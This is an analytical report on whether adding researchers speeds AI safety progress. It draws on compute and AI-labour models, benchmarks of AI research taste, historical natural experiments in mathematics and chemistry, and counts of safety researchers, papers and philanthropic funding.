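*The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* attributes at least 77% of the growth in American ideas since the early 1960s to growth in research inputs other than labour. If we compare only headcount with output, we could wrongly attribute much of that growth to added researchers.

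In AI research the main piece of equipment is computing power, or compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study how far AI could speed up the research that produces better AI. They separate human labour, the compute that researchers use for experiments, and the compute that runs AI systems as research workers. Total research effort then grows at a weighted average of the three growth rates:

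growth in effort = (s₁ × growth in human labour) + (s₂ × growth in experimental compute) + (s₃ × growth in AI labour)

The weights s₁, s₂ and s₃ are each input's share of the research budget. The reasoning is that a well-run organisation moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. An input that takes a third of the budget then accounts for a third of the increase in research when all inputs grow by 1%.

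Suppose salaries are a third of an organisation's research budget. Cunningham's team cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If headcount rises by 1% and compute stays the same, effort rises by about 0.33%. If λ is 0.5, progress then speeds up by about 0.17%, compared with 0.5% if compute also rises by 1%.

The return on an additional safety researcher therefore depends on what else the budget pays for. A group that does mathematical theory spends almost everything on salaries, so its effort grows nearly in proportion to its staff. A team that trains and tests large models may gain little from a new researcher if everyone has to wait for the same chips. A funder who pays for people but not for compute could see low returns and wrongly attribute them to crowding.

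The weighted average is reliable only for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on whether researchers can replace compute or need more of it. Cunningham's team describe the existing estimates as inconclusive. The ideal test would give research groups randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but that is expensive. As a cheaper option, Cunningham's team propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. AI companies' growth figures are little help because staff and compute have grown together, as the inputs did in the American productivity data. Staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

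### AI as research labour

AI systems that do research add to a field's effort without adding to its headcount. Cunningham's team describe the number of effective AI researchers as KC^γ, where K is the compute that runs them, C is their level of capability, and γ (gamma) measures how much a more capable system is worth in extra copies of a weaker one. An organisation can therefore increase its AI labour by buying more compute or by running a better model on the compute it has.

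Research effort may already be growing fast. Cunningham's team quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In surveys the team collected, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about four, which the team consider very likely too high.

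AI help on this scale inflates an exponent fitted over time, as any improvement in tools would. If AI doubles what each researcher can do in a year while headcount rises by 25%, the fitted β is 4.1 even if returns to adding people are linear. An analyst could correct for this with data on how much AI labour each organisation uses, but Cunningham's team found no published figures for spending on AI labour.

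There is now direct evidence that AI can do part of a researcher's job well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, including one on training models to withstand adversarial prompts (inputs written to make a model misbehave). The tested model decided what to try, and a separate AI coder, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

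The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. In terms of the inputs above, choosing better experiments has the same effect as using a faster chip. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the estimated pace of progress depends heavily on which output one measures.

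Spending more on AI labour also seemed to help, though less clearly. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, total costs rose by 53% and efficiency rose by 38%, with a 95% interval from a 14% loss to more than a doubling.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, clear scores, which many safety problems lack. When they hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the scores visible, so the lower figure may understate how the model would compare with people who also couldn't see them. In the transcripts, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment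 to check.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the human submissions did either.

The problems in TasteVal were chosen in advance, so it doesn't test the choice of what to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined that choice for AI safety in *TASTE*. They showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. However, the correct answers were researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced more.

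If AI can replace researchers in every part of the work, a field's total effort will depend less on headcount as AI labour grows. In a field with 100 people and AI labour equivalent to another 100, hiring one more person raises total effort by 0.5%. Once the AI labour is equivalent to 900 people, the same hire raises it by 0.1%. The new person does as much work as before, but an exponent fitted to headcount would be much lower.

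The effect is the opposite if some of the work still needs human judgement. Suppose choosing projects and checking results take a fifth of a researcher's time, and AI can do everything else almost immediately. Each person can then complete five times as many projects. Provided there is enough compute, total output is again proportional to headcount, and each new researcher adds five times as much as before. But new researchers would have to be good at judging projects, since someone whose main skill was running experiments would add very little.

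## Natural experiments in which researchers arrived, left or changed field

A correlation between a research group's size and its output can't show the effect of adding researchers, because successful groups also attract money and talent. Sometimes a purge, a migration or a death changes the number of researchers for reasons unrelated to how well their work was going. Economists treat such events as natural experiments. They usually compare the change in output among affected researchers with the change among similar researchers whom the event barely affected, a method called difference-in-differences. If output rises from 100 papers to 130 in fields that received newcomers, and from 100 to 120 in fields that didn't, economists would attribute 10 of the 30 additional papers to the newcomers.

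The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and that the event did not affect the comparison group. Suppose newcomers to one field push work into the comparison field, so that the first publishes 10 fewer papers and the second 10 more. The estimated effect is −20 papers, although total output hasn't changed. Comparing fields can therefore show who gained and who lost, but it is weaker evidence about total output.

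### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact and specialised in different subjects. Soviet authors published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. They averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for American mathematicians.

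Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, followed about 29,000 American mathematicians who had published before 1990. They calculated how closely the mix of each mathematician's earlier papers across 63 fields matched the Soviet mix. Those with little overlap were the comparison group.

Americans whose work overlapped with that of the Soviets published less after 1992. Compared with no correlation, a perfect correlation with the Soviet mix of research topics reduced output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over 17 years, about a third of the American average. Few people's work overlapped that much. The average correlation among doctoral advisers was 0.09, which implies a loss of only about 3%.

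The quarter of Americans with the most overlap also wrote roughly a fifth fewer papers in the top 10% by citations. Many people with high overlap stopped publishing, especially those with less than ten years' experience.

These losses occurred even though ideas did spread. The share of American citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until a Soviet visitor turned out to know the relevant methods. Highly exposed Americans who wrote papers with émigrés avoided the fall in highly cited papers, but they didn't write more of them than before. (They may also have been better mathematicians to begin with, since nobody assigned coauthors at random.)

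To estimate the effect on total output, Borjas and Doran predicted how much each group of Americans would have published in 1992–1999 from its record before 1992:

| | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
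| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 | +371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 | −236 |

The émigrés' papers roughly replaced papers that Americans would otherwise have written. Given the margin of error, the true difference in the total could be anywhere from about −607 to +135 papers, which rules out the émigrés having added their 371 papers to what Americans would have published anyway.

The long-run evidence is weaker. For 1992–2008, Borjas and Doran used a different method and found 284 more papers a year than expected, with a range from about −42 to +610. The émigrés wrote 432 papers a year in that period, which falls within the range, so the estimate is compatible with no crowding out.

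We can't infer much about the scaling exponent (β) from either estimate. The émigrés increased the number of mathematicians in the sample by only about 1.2%, so linear scaling would have added about 115 papers a year in the 1990s and 92 over the longer period. Both numbers are within the estimates' margins of error. The 1990s result looks worse than linear only if we account for the émigrés being far more productive than the average American mathematician.

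The totals also leave out everyone who first published after 1989. Borjas and Doran looked at doctoral students separately. Students with a Soviet adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only 3% had one. Students whose American advisers did Soviet-style research published less. On net, the average student published about 0.03 fewer papers a year.

### German chemists who fled to the United States

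A different migration seems to have increased output in the fields that received newcomers. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics, and 26 of the chemistry professors and lecturers who lost their posts at German and Austrian universities later worked in the United States. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) used American patents from 1920 to 1970 to measure these émigrés' influence. They compared 60 patent classes in which émigrés held patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists held them.

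After 1933, American inventors received about 75 more patents a year in each émigré class than the comparison predicts, an increase of 31%. Moser and colleagues excluded the émigrés' own patents, so the increase is an effect on other people's work.

The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and colleagues used only the variation due to the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been planning for the American market. The estimate rose to 71%. One possible explanation, based on historical accounts, is that antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields, which would have made the simple comparison too low.

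Inventors who had already patented in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive, and did slightly worse than other inventors or about the same, depending on the method. The growth came from new people. Each year, 58 more inventors than expected patented in a given émigré class for the first time, an increase of 35%, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes.

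Patents and new inventors both rose by about a third, so there is no sign that output per inventor increased. The two numbers have to move together to some extent, because most inventors in the data have only one patent. Most of the new inventors didn't come from the other classes in the study, but they could have come from other kinds of engineering, where their absence would have reduced output.

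The size of the effect is also hard to believe. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, counting a patent once for each class it belongs to. Only 13 of the émigré professors held American patents, with a total of 157 over the entire period. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were part of a wider movement that included younger chemists, 34 of whom they identify in the United States.

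Collaborators passed on some of the émigrés' knowledge too, but the 47 people who patented with an émigré had only 568 patents after 1933. Part of the increase probably had other causes, because when Moser and colleagues allowed each class its own growth trend, many estimates for individual years were no longer statistically significant.

### Why the two migrations had different effects

The two studies largely agree that researchers already in a field gained little or nothing when experts arrived. They differ mainly in whether new people could enter the field.

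The number of jobs in American mathematics was almost fixed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments rose from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the leading 82 institutions it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly after adjusting for inflation. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused. When an émigré took a post, someone else therefore usually went without one. In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed.

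Chemists had more places to work, since companies such as Eastman Kodak employed émigrés and patented their inventions. The rise in first-time inventors shows that the number of people in these fields could grow.

Mathematicians also competed for limited journal space, whereas the number of patents available to chemists is not fixed (though one patent can prevent others from patenting the same invention). Borjas and Doran compared countries to test whether competition for jobs and journal space mattered. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, those working on topics common in Soviet mathematics lost more output where more émigrés had settled, and also where mathematicians published more in journals they shared with other countries. Ten countries are too few to measure the two effects precisely, but the results suggest that both kinds of competition mattered.

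New knowledge alone can't explain the difference, because both groups of émigrés brought a lot of it. Their knowledge may have been more useful in chemistry, where American inventors had been relatively weak in the émigrés' fields. Before 1933, American inventors received an average of 149 patents a year per émigré class, compared with 218 per class elsewhere.

The studies also differ in that Moser and colleagues include inventors who started after the émigrés arrived, while Borjas and Doran's totals leave out newcomers. If Moser and colleagues had counted only inventors who were already active, they would have found no benefit either.

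AI safety resembles chemistry more than mathematics to the extent that new funding creates jobs and researchers can post papers online without waiting for journal space. It resembles mathematics where something stays fixed as the field grows, such as the number of experienced supervisors or the attention of the AI company staff who decide which safety methods to use. Newcomers competing for these could displace each other's work even if they all find jobs.

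The effect of newcomers also depends on their experience. The Soviet émigrés were accomplished mathematicians who competed for senior posts, whereas many of the people who join AI safety are at the start of their careers. Beginners are less likely to displace established researchers, but they also bring less knowledge that the field lacks. The Soviet influx was also a one-off increase of about 1%, while McAleese estimated that technical AI safety has grown by 28% a year.

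### Departments that lost scientists

The Nazi dismissals also show what happened to the scientists who stayed behind. In 1933 and 1934, German universities lost about 14% of their physicists, 13% of their chemists and 18% of their mathematicians. The losses were uneven, so *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) could compare scientists in departments that lost colleagues with those in departments that lost none, using publications from 1925 to 1938.

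Waldinger found no fall in the output of scientists in depleted departments, although one would be expected if working near more colleagues makes scientists more productive. He found none even when he counted only colleagues with the same specialisation, such as other theoretical physicists. He also found that changes in funding were unlikely to explain the result.

This is evidence against increasing returns within departments. If the remaining scientists publish as much as before, the department loses only the output of those who left, so returns are constant for people of equal ability. That fits the exponent of almost exactly 1.0 that Burghardt and colleagues found for institutions.

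Losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and losing a better one reduced it by more. Output fell only for scientists who had written with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years. Many of the coauthors worked at other universities, so the exchange of ideas seems to depend on working together rather than on being in the same building.

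Si and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in the life sciences. After an eminent scientist died unexpectedly, high-quality output fell only among collaborators whose publications and citations were closely related to the scientist's.

The expulsion of mathematics professors hurt their departments' PhD students more than it hurt the professors' colleagues. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the expulsions to study these students and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. If the same is true in AI safety, adding students without adding good supervisors would reduce output per person, and the damage would appear years later in the students' careers.

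*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of scientists through the dismissals with the loss of buildings through the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of scientists caused a lasting fall in output of 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of buildings and equipment caused a temporary fall of 0.05. These figures suggest that people were harder to replace than laboratories, but they can't be converted into an exponent without knowing how much output varied.

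The comparison may not hold for AI safety, where some experiments need large amounts of computing power. The evidence from German universities in the 1930s also concerns established scientists leaving, and hiring beginners may not have the opposite effect. The finding about colleagues and coauthors probably applies better to AI safety, because scientists then already collaborated over long distances by letter.

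### Fields after the death of a leading scientist

The number of researchers in a field may matter less if a few people determine what the rest work on. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of eminent life scientists who died early with similar fields whose leaders had not died.

An earlier version of the paper covers 452 such deaths. Azoulay and colleagues found that the dead scientist's collaborators published far fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more on average. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Their authors were often new to the field and drew on different earlier research.

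More papers by outsiders do not necessarily mean more papers in total. Suppose collaborators wrote 20 of a field's 100 papers each year and outsiders wrote the other 80. If the collaborators' output falls by 40% and the outsiders' output rises by 8.6%, the field still publishes about 99 papers. The death would change who does the research and what it is about, but would hardly change the amount.

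Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive. They also find that outsiders enter only where the field is reasonably open to their ideas, and they list money and social ties among the obstacles, as well as differences in thinking. If they are right, a field organised around a few people could double in size and gain fewer new approaches than its headcount suggests, because most newcomers would extend the leaders' work.

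This could happen in AI safety if a few senior researchers and funders decide which projects get support. But outsiders can publish criticism online without a leader's approval, and some of the work needs no laboratory. New funders and organisations also let newcomers enter the field without anyone leaving. The study covers mature fields in which an eminent scientist had had years to build a position, so the effect may be smaller in AI safety, where much of the work is only a few years old.

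### Researchers who change field

A fast-growing field has to recruit people from other fields, and they may be less productive than they were before. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, found that the impact of a new paper or patent falls steeply as researchers move further from their earlier work. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2025), they used 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015. Papers further from an author's earlier work were harder to publish, got fewer citations and were less likely to be among the 5% most cited.

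Most of this evidence is correlational. People may change direction because their earlier work was going badly, which would make the change look more harmful than it is. The COVID-19 pandemic came closer to a natural experiment, since an outside event gave scientists in many fields a reason to switch. Papers about COVID-19 were cited more than other papers because demand for the information was high, but the penalty for moving further from earlier work remained. Scientists still chose whether to switch, so the pandemic does not completely remove the problem.

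Hill and colleagues report that the pivot penalty appears across fields, career stages, levels of productivity, and collaboration and funding contexts. A referee for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, was less convinced. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the referee suggested that journals' preferences might have changed or that the rewards of a pivot might arrive later, and wanted more attention to the benefits of pivoting.

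Newcomers' lower productivity does not by itself make β fall below 1. Suppose people produce 40% less in their first year in a field than in later years. If the field grows by 50% every year, a third of its members are always new, so average output per person stays 13% below that of experienced members, and total output grows exactly as fast as headcount.

Output per person falls only when growth speeds up. If the field goes from 10% growth a year to 50%, the share of newcomers rises from 9% to 33%, and output per person drops by about 10%. Output per person recovers if growth slows again. A funder who judges AI safety during a hiring boom could mistake a temporary drop caused by training newcomers for permanently diminishing returns.

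The penalty probably varies widely among people who join AI safety. A machine learning researcher who starts testing language models for dangerous behaviour may barely have to change direction, whereas a physicist or philosopher may have to learn most of the technical background. If the field recruits from nearby subjects first, later recruits will come from further away and the average penalty will rise. This would reduce β even if growth were steady.

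Experienced researchers are also expensive to redirect. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for research on particular topics. According to the American Council on Science and Health, Myers compared the wording of applicants' earlier abstracts with that of each call for proposals. Scientists mostly applied when the two were already similar.

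Myers concludes that even a small change of direction takes a lot of money. According to the abstract of a draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies usual funding of about $333,000. According to the published abstract, the extra cost may be worthwhile because targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists.

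Persuading researchers to change direction should sometimes cost less in AI safety than in medicine, because students have no established research programme to give up and some experienced researchers may switch because they are worried about AI. For others, it could cost more, since AI companies can offer them very large salaries. A funder with $1 million could persuade one senior scientist to change direction or support several junior researchers. The better choice depends on whether the junior researchers would have anyone to supervise them.

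## Counts of AI safety researchers, papers and money

The evidence from mathematics, chemistry and medicine is indirect. A direct estimate for AI safety needs counts of researchers and of their output that cover the same people and years. Several groups have counted one or the other, but they define the field very differently. For 2023, one count is about a hundred safety papers and another implies more than 10,000.

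### Researchers

McAleese has made the most detailed public counts of people working on AI safety. In 2022 McAleese estimated about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and another 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025 the estimates had risen to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

McAleese got the 2025 numbers by searching for AI safety organisations, looking at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and guessing intuitively how many people worked full-time on safety. The technical list has 70 organisations with 645 full-time equivalents (FTEs), 620 of them at organisations that still exist. The largest entry is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, and a few entries are people working alone. Some organisations mainly train or host researchers, so not every FTE is a researcher.

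The figures for earlier years are less reliable than the 2025 total, because McAleese assumes that each organisation has been its present size since it started. Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs on the list and a starting date of 2010, so the series shows 30 people there in 2010. It shows about 50 people in the whole field in 2015. A reader who was around at the time guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

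An exponential curve fitted to this series grows by 21% a year. The 2022 version grew by 28%, but it assumed that organisations start with one person and add staff steadily until they reach their current size. The new version counts only growth from new organisations, not from hiring by existing ones, so the lower rate is not evidence that the field's growth has slowed.

Comparing the 2022 and 2025 estimates directly has a different problem, which is that the 2025 list is longer. Adding up its entries for organisations that already existed in 2022 gives a second figure for that year:

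| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, as estimated at the time | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Technical FTEs, from the 2025 list | 400 | 620 | 16% |
| Non-technical FTEs, as estimated at the time | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Non-technical FTEs, from the 2025 list | 290 | 490 | 19% |

The estimates made at the time probably overstate growth, since the 2022 count missed organisations that the 2025 count included. The 2025 list understates growth because it uses organisations' 2025 sizes for 2022. For technical work, the true growth rate is probably between 16% and 26% a year. For non-technical work, most of the apparent fivefold increase comes from counting more organisations.

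The 2025 count may also be too low. Another reader pointed out that McAleese has consistently revised past years' counts upward. The old series had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the new one has more than 100. The reader calculated that the current total could be too low by 50% to 100% if the next revision is similar. But part of the revision comes from the new assumption about organisations' size, so the undercount is probably smaller than that.

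A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley raised the more basic objection that McAleese counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics work on safety without using that label, and the list leaves out many Chinese groups. It also gives the Center 10 technical FTEs, while the researcher estimated 18. McAleese accepted that the number is a proxy for the size of the field.

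Other errors make the count too high. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The non-technical list counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

Counts of safety staff at AI companies are the most uncertain. McAleese's technical list includes 85 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff at those three companies and xAI. The total was about 373 out of more than 11,000 people, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column. OpenAI had about 200 of the safety staff and xAI had two or three.

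Using Olson's figure for the three companies would raise McAleese's technical total for 2025 from 620 to about 900. But Olson doesn't define a safety role, so the figure may include people who moderate content or write company policy. Neither count shows how fast the companies' safety teams have grown. If those teams have grown faster than independent organisations, the growth rates in the table are too low.

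No comparable count seems to exist for 2026.

### Papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks published research on new technologies, has the broadest count of papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output rose by 312% over the period, or about 33% a year. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of AI research was growing too. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and almost the same growth, 315%.

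ETO defines AI safety research as work that helps AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. Methods for stopping a credit-scoring program from discriminating or for explaining why an image classifier made a mistake would count. Most policy research doesn't. ETO made the definition broad on purpose and warns that people with a narrower idea of AI safety may have a different body of research in mind.

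ETO trained a classifier to apply this definition to millions of articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff first labelled 2,806 articles by hand from their titles and abstracts. In tests, about 73% of the articles that the classifier marked as safety research were safety research, and it found about 80% of all the safety articles. If these rates hold for the whole literature, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and the true total is about 41,000 instead of 45,000. They may not hold, because ETO took some of the labelled articles from conferences and workshops related to safety. The definition is also hard for people to apply. When a second person labelled 256 of the articles, the two labels matched 75% of the time.

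ETO's newest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of all AI articles, which implies a total of about 2 million. Safety's share of AI research would then be just under 3%.

The old and new editions don't form one consistent series. In the old data, 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The new figure is lower, even though the new period drops 2018 and adds 2024, when researchers published far more. ETO has since improved its data on authors' affiliations, which probably explains most of the drop. Counts for the newest years are also incomplete because articles take time to reach ETO's sources, so recent growth looks slower than it was.

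In the new data, the yearly number of safety articles rose by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India between 2019 and 2024. The institutions with the most articles were Carnegie Mellon University (646), Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). None of the three appears on McAleese's technical list, which supports the objection that the list misses much of academia.

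A much narrower count, from 2026, covers three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019, and classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers:

| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
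| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

This count defines AI safety as research on advanced models and on systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. It puts fairness in a separate category and most work on reliability and explainability in another, while ETO counts all of these as AI safety. The largest topic is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers, followed by training models to behave as intended, with 457.

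The two counts differ mainly because they cover different amounts of literature. If ETO's 45,000 safety articles are 2% of AI research, there were about 2.25 million AI articles from 2018 to 2023. The three conferences accepted 22,661 papers from 2019 to 2023, about a hundredth as many. Of those, 215 (0.9%) were safety papers, compared with 2% in ETO's data. On this rough calculation, wider coverage makes ETO's count about 100 times larger, and its broader definition of safety roughly doubles it again. The definition may have a larger effect than this, since safety research may make up a larger share of papers at leading conferences than in the average AI journal.

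The counts also grow at very different rates. Safety papers at the conferences increased 11-fold between 2019 and 2023, while ETO's average growth rate implies only a threefold increase over four years. The count in *Whose Safety?* also grew quickly, rising 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, compared with 29-fold for the conference count. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow counts of researchers in a new field grow faster than broad ones, and this seems to be true of papers too. Research on bias and robustness was already well established in 2019, when some of the topics in the narrow counts hardly existed.

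Some of the growth at the conferences has little to do with the amount of safety research. They accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so safety papers would have increased 4.5-fold even if their share had stayed the same. Changes in vocabulary may also have added to the count. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so a study of classifier robustness could have been counted as safety research once authors started to describe such work in terms of AI safety.

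The conference count also misses work that researchers publish elsewhere, such as preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about AI control (ways to prevent harm even if a model tries to cause it). Only five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave to study the behaviour. Both are active topics, so the numbers are probably low because researchers publish much of this work elsewhere.

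The most important result for comparing papers with people is that most of the growth in safety papers came from those with no detected link to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders. The project searched each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of these names. It found a link for 5 of the 9 papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve, though it probably missed about 10% of links to organisations. Papers with a link increased 30-fold, while papers without one increased 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

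McAleese's list covers mostly the organisations behind the first group. Dividing all the conference papers by McAleese's FTEs would make researchers seem to have become far more productive, because most of the additional papers came from people the headcount leaves out. Using only the papers with a link would be better, but some of those come from academics who received a grant and don't work at any listed organisation.

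### Money

Funding figures are harder to compare than headcounts because they mix money donors have committed with money they have only said they will give. The best series comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much as in 2024. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

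Coefficient's own figures start in 2024. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives roughly $46 million for 2023, but its figure covers research and governance, so the increase to $168 million in 2024 may partly reflect a change of definition. There is no figure for 2022 on the same basis. Other philanthropic funders are much smaller than Coefficient. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed a little over $60 million to AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million.

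Funders commit money before it is all spent, because many grants last several years. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. If both spend the money evenly, they will spend about $58 million of the roughly $138 million in the first year. A few large grants can also make up most of a year's total. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is the $160 million it recently approved for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

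Spending also doesn't rise in step with headcount. Coefficient encourages the organisations it funds to ask for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent, and neither adds a researcher directly. McAleese's 2025 list gives Redwood 10 FTEs. At that size, $35 million a year would be $3.5 million per person, so Redwood presumably plans to hire many more people, buy a lot of computing power, or both. Coefficient also writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, some of the extra money may raise existing researchers' pay before it increases their number.

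Philanthropic totals leave out spending by governments and AI companies. McAleese's two lists include 75 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, whom the British government pays. Companies may spend more on their own safety teams than any foundation gives. If each of the 373 people in Olson's count cost $1 million a year in pay and computing power, the total would be $373 million, more than Coefficient committed in 2025.

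Donors connected to AI companies have promised far larger sums, but most of that money isn't specifically for safety research. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised to grant $1 billion across all its causes over the following year, as Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. The foundation has also made an initial commitment of $25 billion to two programmes, one on life sciences and one on "AI resilience". The second includes protection against biological threats and work on model safety, which is to fund independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

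Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price in November 2026 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Pollard gives. The company matches employees' donations at up to three to one (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

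| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | Committed to AI safety |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | Committed to AI safety |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | More than $1 billion | Expected commitments to AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026–27 | $1 billion | Promised grants for all causes |
| OpenAI Foundation, no end date given | $25 billion | Initial commitment to life sciences and AI resilience |
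| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | Revocable pledge for all causes |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About $75 billion | Planned transfer of shares |

The value of the founders' pledge depends on Anthropic's share price. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their holdings at about $99 billion, based on the latest private share price. The same 80% pledge was therefore worth $79 billion then and $112 billion a month later. In its filing, Anthropic describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable.

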